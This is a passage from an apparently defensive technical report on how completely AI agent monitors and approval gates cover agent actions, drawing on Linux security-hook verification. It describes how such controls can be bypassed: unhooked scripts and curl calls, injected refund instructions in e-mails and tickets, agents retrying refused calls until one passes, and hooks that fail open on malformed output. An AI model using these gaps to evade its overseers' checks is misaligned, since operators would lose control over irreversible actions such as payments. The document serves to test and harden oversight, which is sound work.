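In the X server, 38% of variables depended on a request, whereas in the agent the e-mail could influence anything the model writes, including which tool it calls and every argument. The table follows the six steps of the running example.

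| Step | What the e-mail can influence | Hook that the rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| The e-mail arrives | Nothing yet | None |
| The agent looks up an order | Which order | Before the lookup |
| It saves a note | The contents of shared memory | Before the write |
| It runs a script | Which commands run, and what they do | Before the script, and at each file, process and network operation it performs |
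| It issues a refund | Whether to pay, and on which order | Before the refund |
| It delegates the courier claim | Which agent gets the task | Before the handover, with all the same hooks in the second agent |

Step 4 of the method is then to look for hooks to merge or remove. The lookup and the refund both go through the point where the framework runs tools. The rule doesn't allow a single yes-or-no permission there, because one operation reads an order and the other pays out money. A single hook location is still possible if the framework reports which operation it is about to perform, which requires tools to declare what they do.

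The gateway in front of the payment provider has to check the refund even when the framework has already checked it, because the script can reach the provider without going through the framework's check. The method would remove the gateway's check only if every path to the provider went through the framework's check first.

The exercise also reveals some gaps in the rule. A refund's amount is neither an object the agent picks nor a branch in the code, so a hook that reported only "refund, order 4471" would satisfy the rule and still allow a 600-euro refund for a lamp. The hook must also send the arguments. A request to export all orders doesn't pick a particular order, and the tool missed three hooks in the X server for the same reason. Muthukumaran and colleagues suggest treating the whole collection as security-sensitive in such cases, and the shop could do the same.

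The rule also gives no reason for a hook when the e-mail arrives, or when the framework automatically loads old notes at the start of a session, because nobody has chosen anything. A monitor that tracks sources needs to label the data at exactly those moments. With Maloyan and Namiot's recording hooks added, the shop would need these hook points:

- a decision before each tool call, on the final arguments;
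- a decision before each write to memory and each handover to another agent;
- a decision on the files, processes and network connections that a script uses;
- a record of sources when outside messages, tool results, stored notes or another agent's reports enter the model's input.

OWASP's draft has events for most of these points, but none for what a script does after it starts.

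## How anyone could check that no path is missed

A framework could offer every hook on that list and still have a path that bypasses them all. Most designs for agent monitors, including those of Uchibeke, Chinaei, and Maloyan and Namiot, assume that no such path exists, an assumption that would be much more useful if someone could test it.

Researchers at IBM built two tools to check that the LSM hooks in Linux cover every path, one that analyses the source code and one that records what a running kernel does. Both found faults that the kernel's developers had missed.

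### Labelling values as checked

*Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) examined the kernel's code without running it. CQUAL finds errors in C programs. Every variable in C has a type, such as a number or a reference to a file. CQUAL lets a programmer add a label to the type and reports places where the labels conflict.

The researchers used two labels. A reference to a file, process, network socket or similar object starts as "unchecked". A function that reads or changes such an object accepts only "checked" references, and only a hook can turn one into the other. In this invented example, the programmer has forgotten the hook:

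```c
void lock_file(struct file * $checked f);

struct file * $unchecked f = find_file(number);
lock_file(f);   /* CQUAL reports an error here */
```

CQUAL follows the labels from one function to the next, so it can detect a missing hook even when the kernel finds the file in one function and uses it several calls later.

The kernel had too many of these variables to label by hand, so a modified compiler located them and scripts added the labels. CQUAL at the time gave each variable a single label throughout a function, so a hook couldn't change the label partway through. The scripts worked around this by creating a second, checked variable after each hook. A separate analysis looked for paths through the function that bypassed the hook.

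The researchers ran the tool on four parts of Linux 2.4.9 with the LSM hooks added. It produced 524 warnings, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that only set up an object or count how many programs are using it, neither of which needs permission. The researchers identified these "safe" functions by hand and ran the analysis again.

| Part of the kernel | Warnings at first | Warnings without the safe functions |
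|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 |

Zhang and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find only a couple of exploitable faults. They demonstrated one in file locking, which lets a program reserve a file for its own use. The kernel looked up the file from a number that the program supplied, and a hook checked that file. The kernel then passed the number instead of the checked file to a later function, which looked the file up again. If another part of the program changed which file the number referred to between the two lookups, the kernel locked a file that the hook had never checked. Later kernels included a fix.

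The LSM developers avoided the system call boundary because of this same kind of race, so moving a hook inside the kernel isn't enough to prevent it. The path had a hook, so a test that only counted hook calls would have passed it. CQUAL found the fault because the second lookup produced a new, unchecked reference.

CQUAL can also miss faults. In the 2002 work, it ignored global variables (less than 2% of the objects concerned) and could wrongly treat an object as checked when the kernel had taken it from another object's field. Fraser, Petroni and Arbaugh describe a more general weakness in *Applying Flow-sensitive CQUAL to Verify MINIX Authorization Check Placement*. They ran a newer version, in which a hook can change a variable's label, on about 25,000 lines of the MINIX 3 operating system. The analysis took less than three seconds, but they had to add 198 labels by hand, in addition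 to the 873 that a script added.

CQUAL accepts an unlabelled value wherever the program uses it, so a forgotten label can hide a missing check. Early in the experiment, the researchers missed a call for this reason and found it only by reading the code. They call the tool "insecure by default" and suggest a mode that would treat everything unlabelled as a possible problem. A forgotten label would then cause false alarms, which are much safer than missed checks.

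An agent framework could build the same idea into its code. The function that runs tools would accept only an "approved call", and only the code that consults the monitor could create one. A developer who added a new way to start a tool and forgot the hook would get an error. This would cover the framework's own code but not the shop's script, which runs as a separate program.

### Looking for inconsistent checks

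The companion tool, by Edwards and colleagues, relies on the assumption that most hooks are in the right place. If the kernel usually makes a certain check before an operation, the cases where it doesn't are worth examining. To find them, the researchers modified the kernel to record every system call, every access to an important object and every check that a hook made.

One of their rules is path insensitivity. If the same instruction accesses the same kind of data during the same system call with the same inputs, the kernel should have made the same checks, whatever route it took through the code. For two accesses *x* and *y* in the log, the rule is:

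If *op*(*x*) = *op*(*y*) and *event*(*x*) = *event*(*y*), then *A*(*x*) = *A*(*y*).

Here *op* is the instruction and the data it accesses, *event* is the system call with its inputs, and *A* is the set of checks. At the shop, a similar rule would require the same refund request to trigger the same hook calls whether the first or the second agent made it.

Other inconsistencies need a person's judgement. The tool first tests whether all accesses in a system call had the same checks. If they didn't, it divides them into smaller groups, first by the call's inputs, then by the type of object, then by the particular object and so on, until every group is consistent. Someone then reviews the groups.

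The system call `fcntl` shows how this works. It does several different things to an open file, depending on the command a program gives it:

1. One command sets the file's owner, the process that receives signals about activity on the file. The kernel made two checks, a general one for `fcntl` and a specific one for changing the owner.
2. Another command gives up a lease, a kind of temporary claim on the file. As a side effect, the kernel reset the owner to zero. It made only the general check.
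3. The two commands are different inputs, so they don't violate the path rule. But the tool showed that both groups accessed the same field, `f_owner`, after different checks.
4. The researchers read the code and confirmed that a program could clear the owner without passing the specific check. They also found a network driver through which a process could make itself the owner without it.

Edwards and colleagues found three faults, including this one. While investigating it, they found that a program could also choose which signal the kernel would send, again without the specific check. The third fault was in `setgroups16`, an old version of the call that changes a process's groups, which lacked the hook that the current version had. The standard C library no longer offered a way to call the old version, so the researchers wrote a small assembly program to prove that the fault was real.

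The kernel's developers fixed all three but left a fourth anomaly that CQUAL had also flagged. A program can map a file into its memory and then read it like any other memory. The kernel checks permission for each ordinary file read but not for reads of a mapped file, so the program can keep reading after it loses permission. The developers decided that a file needing a check at every read must not be mapped.

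Recording one system call in 20 increased the running time of a set of benchmarks by just over 10%, from 3 minutes 4 seconds to 3 minutes 24 seconds. The researchers didn't record every call because the log would have grown faster than the disk could store it. They noticed no loss of relevant information, since the benchmarks repeated the same calls many times, but sampling would more easily miss an attack that happens only once.

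### What each method misses

The file-locking fault would have been hard to find by running ordinary programs, because they have no reason to switch files in the middle of a call. CQUAL found it without running anything. But a simple "checked" label would have missed the `f_owner` fault, because the general check had already run. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of their method with a separate label for each kind of check, but it requires knowing which checks each operation needs, and they relied on the runtime tool to determine that.

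The runtime tool can check only the code that runs during testing. One of its main benchmark suites, LMBench, executed only about 20% of the kernel's code. The researchers added other programs, including a vulnerability scanner, but completed a detailed analysis only for the file system.

A tool that looks for inconsistencies also can't detect a check that is missing everywhere. That was a reasonable risk for LSM, which many experienced programmers had reviewed. Agent frameworks are younger, and some have no hook for memory writes or for calls inside a sub-agent. Comparing the paths within such a framework could reveal no inconsistency, so a tester needs a separate list of the operations that should have a hook.

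### Later tools for Linux

In *AutoISES*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid writing the rules by hand. Their tool finds every use of a hook in the source code and collects the data accesses that follow it. If the same accesses repeatedly follow the same hook, the tool infers that they need that hook. The rule for reading and writing files, for instance, consists of 22 accesses. That rule exposed a known fault in Linux 2.6.11, where `readv`, a variant of the ordinary read call, made all 22 without calling the hook.

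The tool inferred 84 rules from the Linux kernel and Xen, a program that runs virtual machines. It used them to report 8 errors, which untrusted programs could reach, and 293 less serious warnings. Six of the errors were real, and the researchers found two more real faults among the 28 warnings they had time to inspect. Five of these eight faults were exploitable, and developers confirmed seven. Nobody inspected the other 265 warnings, so there could be more real faults.

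AutoISES doesn't verify that the hook checked the same object the program then used, so it would miss a fault like the one in file locking. It also ignores the order of branches, so a check on one branch can hide a missing check on another. Finally, it produces no rule for a hook that is never called.

*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar idea to Linux 4.18.5, which had grown to 15.8 million lines. The tool starts from 196 known permission checks, 190 of them LSM hooks, and finds other functions that contain these checks. It then works out which operations the checks usually protect and searches for paths from user programs that reach those operations without the checks.

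The main difficulty was indirect calls, where the program looks up which function to call as it runs. The kernel had about 115,000 of them. A simple method that matched functions by type left an average of 81,000 possible targets for each call. PeX used the kernel's conventions for grouping such functions and reduced the average to 6.2 for the 92% of calls it could resolve. Tool calls in an agent framework are indirect in much the same way, because the model supplies a name and the framework looks up the function. A framework with one central lookup would be far easier to analyse than the kernel, but plugins that add their own lookups would make it harder.

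PeX produced 2,088 groups of warnings. The researchers reviewed them by hand and reported 36 errors to the kernel's developers, who confirmed 14. One confirmed error could have let an attacker interfere with the kernel's random number generator, on which much cryptography depends.

Some of the rest led to disagreement about whether a hook was needed. The researchers reported two places where the kernel loaded a file without calling the hook `security_kernel_read_file`. The developers replied that this hook was only for firmware and kernel modules, although its name suggests otherwise and the researchers could find no documentation of the restriction. In another case, some developers thought an administrator check was sufficient and others wanted the LSM hook as well. A tool can test whether a path has a hook, but people first have to agree on whether it needs one. A standard for agents should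 therefore state which effects each hook covers.

Hook placement can also become incomplete after a successful test. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, warn that changes to the kernel may accidentally open holes. Agent products change much faster than the kernel. In a recent example, Claude Code had a second tool for starting shell commands, and hooks on the first tool did not cover it until a certain version. Any test would have to run again with each release.

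### Two layers of hooks in FORGE

Agent researchers have mostly tried to improve coverage by adding hooks. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, wraps the tool-calling code of agent frameworks and also wraps `httpx` and `requests`, two Python libraries for sending web requests. If the shop's refund tool also sent customer data to an unknown website through `requests`, FORGE would treat this as a separate action and apply the policy to it.

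FORGE formally guarantees that an action never runs if the policy forbids it, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts about it. FORGE's hooks are supposed to meet both conditions, but the paper lists exceptions. The monitor misses code that opens a network connection directly, without using either of the libraries FORGE hooks, and code that communicates through a program's standard input and output. If a wrapped function starts several tasks at once, the monitor may also decide before it has received all the relevant events.

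The shop's script would also be a problem here if it sent the refund with `curl`, a separate program for web requests, because it would then use neither library. FORGE could stop the agent from starting the script, but presumably couldn't check the refund it sends.

FORGE's evaluation on the AgentDojo benchmark revealed one gap in coverage. With the researchers' provenance policy and a prompt that repeated the user's request, the benchmark scored 0.9% of attacks as successful. That score includes some attacks in which the agent attempted the attacker's tool calls but FORGE blocked them all. When the researchers counted these as failed attacks, the rate fell to 0.2%. The remaining successes involved the agent's final text reply, which FORGE didn't check in that setup, so its record of allowed and blocked actions might not have revealed them.

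### A conformance test for agents

The test below compares the hooks' records with evidence collected outside the framework to look for such gaps. It is an original proposal that draws on the methods above, not an established procedure.

1. The tester lists the effects that the standard covers, such as payments, messages, file changes, memory writes and tasks for other agents. For each one, the tester lists the known routes. A refund, for example, could come from the refund tool, a script, the second agent or a scheduled job.
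2. The agent runs in a sandbox with harmless substitutes for outside services, including a fake payment provider. Recorders outside the framework log the system calls, the decrypted web traffic and the requests that reach each substitute.
3. A simple monitor attaches to every hook. It allows everything and records the time, the call's identifier and the final arguments.
4. The tester gives the agent tasks that produce each effect by each route, many times and with varied inputs.
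5. A program compares the two sets of records. An effect counts as matched only if an earlier hook call reported the same action on the same object with the same arguments. Every other effect counts as a miss.

The recorders have to be independent because a framework's own log could omit the same paths as its hooks. The comparison of objects and arguments is there to catch faults like the one in file locking. Some results for the shop might look like this:

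| Recorded effect | Closest hook record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 60 euros on order 4471 | Refund tool, order 4471, 60 euros | Matched |
| Refund of 60 euros on order 4472 | Shell command `sh claim.sh` | Miss: the record contains no refund |
| Refund of 600 euros on order 4473 | Refund tool, order 4473, 60 euros | Miss: the amount changed after the check |
| New note in memory | None | Miss |

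The second row would probably cause the most disagreement. The framework called a hook before the script started, and its developers could reasonably say this is all they promised. The standard would have to specify whether a hook on the script is enough, or whether the framework must work with a boundary monitor that checks the refund itself.

A single miss is enough to show that mediation is incomplete, and it identifies the path that needs fixing. If there are no misses, the number of trials determines how much that means. Suppose a fraction *p* of all runs would contain a miss. The chance that *n* independent runs contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

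(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule gave the 6% miss rate compatible with Yuan and colleagues' 48 blocked attacks.

| Runs without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each trial should be a whole run of the agent. If one script sends 500 refunds by the same path, they will probably all match or all be misses, so counting them as 500 trials would make the result look far stronger than it is.

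### Why zero misses may not mean much

The bound applies only to runs like those in the test. After 3,000 refunds through the refund tool, the tester still knows nothing about scripts. Failures are also rarely random. A path usually fails every time if it lacks a hook and usually works if it has one, so the test needs to reach the path without a hook at least once.

Suppose the agent uses an unhooked path in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs. A test of 300 such runs has only about a 3% chance of finding it. The bound of 1% would still be correct, but an attacker who knew about the path could use it every time. `setgroups16` was such a path, because ordinary programs had no convenient way to call it.

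Testing six routes separately, with 300 clean runs for each, would give the shop a bound of 1% per route. For all six bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each would rise to about 1.6%. But these tests cover only the routes somebody thought of. Source code analysis can suggest others, and so can people or AI agents assigned to look for a way around the hooks. If they found none, that would be encouraging, but the 3/*n* rule wouldn't apply because they wouldn't be sampling runs at random.

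The test suits an open-source framework that the shop runs on its own computers, because a tester can search the code for routes and place recorders underneath the agent. With a closed product on the shop's computers, the recorders still work, but the tester has to guess the routes because AutoISES, CQUAL and PeX all need source code.

A closed agent that runs on its provider's servers is even harder to check. The shop can record requests that reach its own payment account or a test mailbox, but it can't record system calls, memory writes or tools that run entirely on the provider's side. The check can't detect a missed effect that leaves no trace outside those servers, so a perfect score might only mean that the recorders covered very little. The provider may also change the agent without telling the shop, and then earlier results no longer apply to the product in use.

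The provider could run the full test itself and publish the results for each version, including the list of routes and the number of runs per route. Customers would have to trust those results unless outside evaluators, like those in the pilot Apollo Research announced with OpenAI, could place their own recorders on the provider's servers.

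## What must follow once a monitor says no

Even a hook on every path prevents nothing if the framework goes ahead with refused actions. Many frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action, and operators can usually cancel a run or limit its time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether actions actually stop in six widely used open-source frameworks and finds at least one case in each where they don't.

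Khan tests four guarantees that an operator would probably expect:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect. Gated actions are those the operator means to keep behind the approval.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, no further action of that run takes effect.

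An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back by itself, for example when it hands over an e-mail for delivery. The guarantees set no deadline for the person's decision, so a framework that held a refund forever would satisfy all four.

### Actions that run during a pause

Suppose the model's reply to the lamp complaint contains two tool calls, a refund of 60 euros and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The shop requires approval for refunds and assumes that a paused agent won't send e-mails either. But the framework suspends only the branch with the refund while it waits for approval, and runs the e-mail call in parallel. If an employee then rejects the refund, the e-mail has already gone out and can't be recalled. Khan calls this a sibling leak.

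An employee who answered faster could not stop the parallel action, because it finishes in the same step that raised the approval request, before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver a decision.

Khan's probes are small workflows with no language model in them. Plain functions stand in for tools, and each writes a log entry when a real action would take effect. Before running each probe, Khan defined what would count as a failure. The results show what the frameworks permit, but not how often it happens.

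| Framework | Action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
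| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| CrewAI | It has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | It lands late, but before CrewAI reports the timeout |

CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run, so it has no pause that could leak. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five leaks come from four independent designs.

LangGraph repeats actions because it restarts an interrupted step from the beginning when it resumes. If a step pays a refund and then asks for approval of a discount voucher, approving the voucher pays the refund again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

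Whether a cancelled tool actually stops depends on details an operator would rarely know. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool written to regularly hand back control stopped cleanly, but the same tool on a worker thread (a separate line of execution within the program) finished its action after the caller had been told it was cancelled. OpenAI's framework handles one related case well, by rejecting time limits on tools it can't interrupt.

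To check that the hand-written probes weren't special cases, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for the Python version of LangGraph, each with one approval and one to three actions. LangGraph works in rounds, and in each round it runs all the ready branches at the same time. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions in later rounds on parallel branches ran, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. So an approval placed directly before a refund does hold that refund, but it doesn't hold actions on other branches in the same round.

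### How often models make such plans

This kind of leak usually happens when a model requests several actions at once. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the runs in which they requested a consequential action together with at least one harmless lookup. Four models, connected to a live copy of LangGraph, then worked on the three tasks most likely to cause leaks. The percentages cover only runs in which the model requested the consequential action.

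| Model | Year of release | Risky plans, all ten tasks | Risky plans, worst task | Leaks in 300 live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 14% | 75% | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 8% | 90% | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 4% | 34% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 2% | 17% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4-flash | 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0, with a different DeepSeek model |

Of the 1,200 live runs, 215 leaked. Every risky plan led to a leak, but the test made that almost certain by putting the approval request on one branch of the workflow and the consequential action on another. In the random workflows, an action that came after its approval on the same branch always waited. The 215 leaks therefore measure how often models make parallel plans on tasks chosen to elicit such plans, and are weak evidence of how often a shop with a sensibly placed approval would pay a refund early. All five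 models also predate the leading ones of late 2026, which may plan differently.

On tasks that Khan didn't write, the models mostly made changes one at a time. In τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 sets of tool calls that included a consequential action, and none of these also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 sets, while Claude never did. Those nine are the closest match to the shop's refund and e-mail, because blocking one change doesn't stop the other.

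The task also matters a lot. When a job plainly consisted of two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o requested both in the same reply in all 500 runs. Such jobs aren't unusual. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes.

An attacker can also ask a model to plan actions in parallel. Khan hid an instruction in a support ticket to issue a refund, and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 runs, Llama 3.3 in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went through during the pause for approval, again in a workflow with the approval on a separate branch.

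There is less evidence from real use. Khan found 13 relevant reports in the public issue trackers of three projects. They describe repeated actions, cancelled runs that kept going, and problems handling several approvals at once, but none describes an action that ran while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. Operators may not notice when this happens.

### Whether the frameworks ever promised this

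Khan calls the four guarantees an implied contract and leaves the frameworks' maintainers to say whether each gap is a fault or a design choice. The argument for an implied contract rests mostly on wording. LangGraph's documentation uses the phrase "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which seems to mean pausing the whole workflow, not just one branch. One of LangGraph's maintainers has also filed an issue about the lack of a proper barrier when a step has several approvals pending.

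A maintainer could reasonably reply that an approval on one branch has only ever held that branch, and that developers run branches in parallel so that one needn't wait for another. Khan answers that someone who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" isn't thinking about scheduling and expects the refund to wait. This is convincing for the refund but less so for the e-mail on the parallel branch, which the shop never said needed approval.

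Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes, is a useful comparison because its documentation makes fewer guarantees. Temporal records each completed step so that a process can continue after a crash. In Khan's tests, it didn't repeat a finished action, even when it replayed the whole history. But a parallel action still took effect while the process waited for approval, and a tool could finish its work after a timeout. A cancelled tool stopped only if it regularly reported back to the engine. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as requiring the tool's cooperation and doesn't suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken guarantees.

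A standard could settle this by requiring each "hold" verdict to include its scope. A monitor might hold only the refund, every call in the same reply, or every effect of the run until someone decides. Any of these scopes is defensible as long as the monitor and the framework use the same one.

### SoundGate, an external gate

Khan argues that if branches run in parallel and an approval stops only its own branch, the framework must make the other branches' actions wait their turn, let them leak, or leave something outside its schedule to decide when each action may take effect. Khan's repair, SoundGate, takes the last approach by requiring a tool to get permission from a separate program immediately before acting.

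The tool sends an identifier for the run, a key that names the action, and a mark if the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released an action with this run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse it again.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
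5. Otherwise, release it.

Cancelling a run also discards the actions it has on hold. A tool that is still running after the cancellation can keep computing, but the gate rejects its requests to act. SoundGate evaluates each action separately, whereas Kairos may also hold the effects that follow a deferred one.

None of the five rules checks whether the run is waiting for a decision. If the shop marks only refunds as needing approval, rule 5 releases the e-mail at once while the refund waits. In Khan's tests of the repair, the parallel action had its own approval mark. SoundGate therefore stops marked actions from leaking, but it doesn't pause the whole run.

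The choice of key also matters. With the key `refund:4471`, the gate would stop a restarted step from paying twice, but it would also block a legitimate second refund in the same run if another item in the order was also broken. A fingerprint of the call's arguments would allow both refunds, but a refund of 599 euros would then count as a new action after someone had rejected one of 600.

Agents can try such variations. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the security of software that coding agents install, explains that when a hook blocks a call, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can retry with a corrected call. These messages help an honest agent that asked for too much, but a manipulated agent can use them to find an amount that passes. This is another reason to report refused calls to monitors.

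With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In scripted tests, it also stopped the repeated and late actions in every framework that had them. Khan ran 20 of τ-bench's retail tasks with automatic approval to check that the gate didn't interfere with ordinary work. It released all 20 changes that the agent requested, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each. The delay is about 10 milliseconds if the gate has to save its decisions to disk before replying, so that they survive a crash. Both delays are short compared with a model's response time, and even shorter compared with a person's.

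Khan also used proof tools to show that the gate's logic never releases a rejected action or releases the same action twice, for any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of a smaller version covered almost 75 million states. These results concern a mathematical model of the gate, so Khan compared the model with the real program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. Random testing had exposed an earlier fault that let a tool resubmit a held action without its approval mark and get it released. A late approval could then release the action a second time.

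Like the tool gateways described earlier, SoundGate can't stop an action that never reaches it. Adding it takes a wrapper of 22 lines in Python or 42 in JavaScript, but a company also has to find every tool that needs the wrapper. Khan again addresses this with a network restriction. Linux lets the tool's process contact only the gate, so a tool the company forgot to wrap fails with a visible error. Shared files and memory need separate restrictions. An approved refund would also need a route to the payment provider, perhaps through the gate's own machine. Khan's confined tests didn't need such a route because their actions were local stand-ins.

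### When the monitor fails

Monitors sometimes crash, time out or return unusable output instead of giving an answer, and many systems then proceed as if the monitor had approved the action.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system in which coding agents improve a program over many rounds. Its hooks stop the agents from reading the code that scores their work, since an agent that knew the test cases could write a program to fit them. If one rule raises an error, EvoTrias logs the error, skips that rule and runs the others. If the whole check times out, none of the rules runs. Ai and colleagues don't say what happens to the agent's request in these cases, but it presumably goes through, because no rule has denied it. As a second protection, EvoTrias keeps the scoring code in a separate service where it can.

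Skipping a failed hook makes more sense when the hook only supplies information. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a scientific agent framework that also logs hook errors and continues. Many of its hooks remind the model of facts about the project, and missing a reminder does less harm than aborting a long run.

Cursor, like Claude Code, lets the action proceed by default when a hook fails. In Claude Code, such failures include error codes, a missing script, a timeout and unreadable output. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that a policy hook with a mistyped path therefore lets every action through. According to Anthropic, a hook that runs a command has a default time limit of ten minutes, so a monitor that hangs could delay a refund for that long and then fail to stop it.

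Claude Code can block the action when a hook fails, through a setting called `onFailure`, and Cursor's documentation describes a similar setting called `failClosed`. Anthropic lists `onFailure` for hooks that run a command or call a web address, but not for hooks that call an MCP tool. Errors in MCP tool hooks let the action continue. Cursor's general hook for tool calls accepts the verdict "ask" but doesn't enforce it, so a monitor that requests a person's approval there may not get it.

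The main argument for failing open is that a broken monitor should not stop work. *Design Decisions*, the documentation for a tool that scans coding agents' prompts and responses, calls it "unacceptable" to block developers because of infrastructure faults and describes scanning as "a guardrail, not a gate". *Enum FailMode*, which documents a setting in a small software library, gives a similar reason for treating a failed hook as "allow" by default, but reserves the stricter mode for jobs such as protecting personal data.

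Failing closed can block actions that a policy allows. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a Cursor user reports that hooks returning an empty value used to allow an action, but blocked it after an update. The editor had stopped accepting the old format.

However, failing open means that every fault in the monitor lets actions through unchecked, and an attacker may be able to cause the fault. *beforeShellExecution hook*, another report on Cursor's forum, describes a hook that tried to block a command but returned malformed JSON, so Cursor ran the command. The suggested fix was to stop pasting the command's text directly into the hook's response. Presumably a misplaced quotation mark was enough to break the JSON, and an injected instruction could easily include one. The reply on the forum agreed that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks.

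A framework's setting can't repair a monitor that itself fails open. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a deny rule had no effect on Windows because Cursor put an invisible character at the start of its message to the hook. The hook's script couldn't read the message, and its error handling returned "allow", which was a valid verdict from the framework's side.

The case for failing closed is stronger for actions that can't be undone. If SoundGate is unreachable, the tool must not act, and Khan accepts that an outage will then delay legitimate work. A separate program can reject a held action after a set time, so that it doesn't wait forever for a person to respond. In a test with a half-second limit, the rejection took effect and a later approval couldn't reverse it. Failing closed is probably right for the shop's refunds, since a customer who waits an extra day loses less than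 a shop that pays a fraudster. It would be a poor rule for looking up an order, because a short outage would stop the agent from answering even simple questions.

A standard should therefore base the failure rule on the action's effect. Irreversible actions would fail closed unless the operator chose otherwise, while lookups could fail open and leave a record. The framework should also report to each monitor which rule applies at each hook, so that the rule is known before an outage. The conformance test proposed earlier could verify this by killing the monitor, delaying its answer or making it return malformed text, and then checking whether the refund reached the fake payment provider.

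## Several monitors on one interface, and protection from removal

The shop may want two monitors, one that looks for fraud and one that removes personal data from anything sent to outside companies. Each could work well alone but interfere with the other. Linux developers have dealt with this problem since LSM began and still haven't fully solved it.

### Stacking modules in Linux

Wright and colleagues recognized in 2002 that security policies do not compose in general, because some explicitly conflict, but they thought some combinations were clearly desirable. LSM left the problem to module developers. The kernel dealt with one primary module and rejected any other that tried to register with the kernel directly. A second module could register only with the first, which had to pass on each request and decide how to combine the answers.

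In practice, this usually meant one module per system. *Progress in security module stacking* (Edge, 2015) describes the workarounds. Each module had to call the checks for capabilities itself. Capabilities are the separate permissions into which Linux divides an administrator's powers. The kernel also called the four hooks of Yama, a small module, before the main module's hooks. Other small modules had no such arrangement, and most Linux distributions had already filled the only slot with a large module such as SELinux or AppArmor.

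Developers had been writing patches for stacking (running several modules together) since at least 2004. By 2013 Casey Schaufler, who created a large module called Smack, had a version meant to solve everything at once, but other developers wanted something simpler. The 21st version, from March 2015, replaced the kernel's single table of hook functions with a list for each hook. The kernel calls the modules on a list in order and stops at the first denial. This design allowed several small modules but still only one large one.

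Large modules couldn't run together partly because they shared LSM's security fields. Each process or file had one field, a pointer to the module's own data. If SELinux and Smack had both used it, each would have overwritten the other's label. Developers fixed this by having the kernel reserve memory for each object and give every module its own part. Kees Cook, in *[GIT PULL] blob-stacking updates for security-next*, submitted the main changes in January 2019 for two newer modules, SARA and Landlock. Developers were still converting less common objects in 2024.

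Other parts of the kernel also assumed a single module. The audit log identified a label by one 32-bit number, which can't represent the labels of two modules. In *[PATCH v39 00/42] LSM*, Schaufler proposed 42 patches in December 2023, and most of their code dealt with auditing. In August 2025, in *[PATCH v6 4/4] Audit*, Paul Moore, who maintains LSM, accepted a separate audit record for the labels of several modules.

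Network packets are still a problem because each has space for only one 32-bit label. In February 2026 Schaufler proposed giving this label to the first module to request it and skipping the related hooks of any other module. Schaufler (2026), in *[PATCH RFC 2/3] LSM*, quotes Moore's objection that a module with a missing hook might fail to enforce its policy. The kernel currently halts if it can't register a hook. Moore wanted to keep that behavior or else have the kernel notify the module of what it had lost. Schaufler replied that a module could check this for itself after registering. Moore (2026), in *[PATCH RFC 3/3] LSM*, preferred to give every module its own packet label, though this would take more work.

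The order of modules can matter too. Miettinen (2021), in *[PATCH v24 00/25] LSM*, tested an earlier set of stacking patches with AppArmor listed before SELinux. The computer failed to start when SELinux was enforcing its policy, and systemd, which starts other services, reported that it could not set SELinux's labels.

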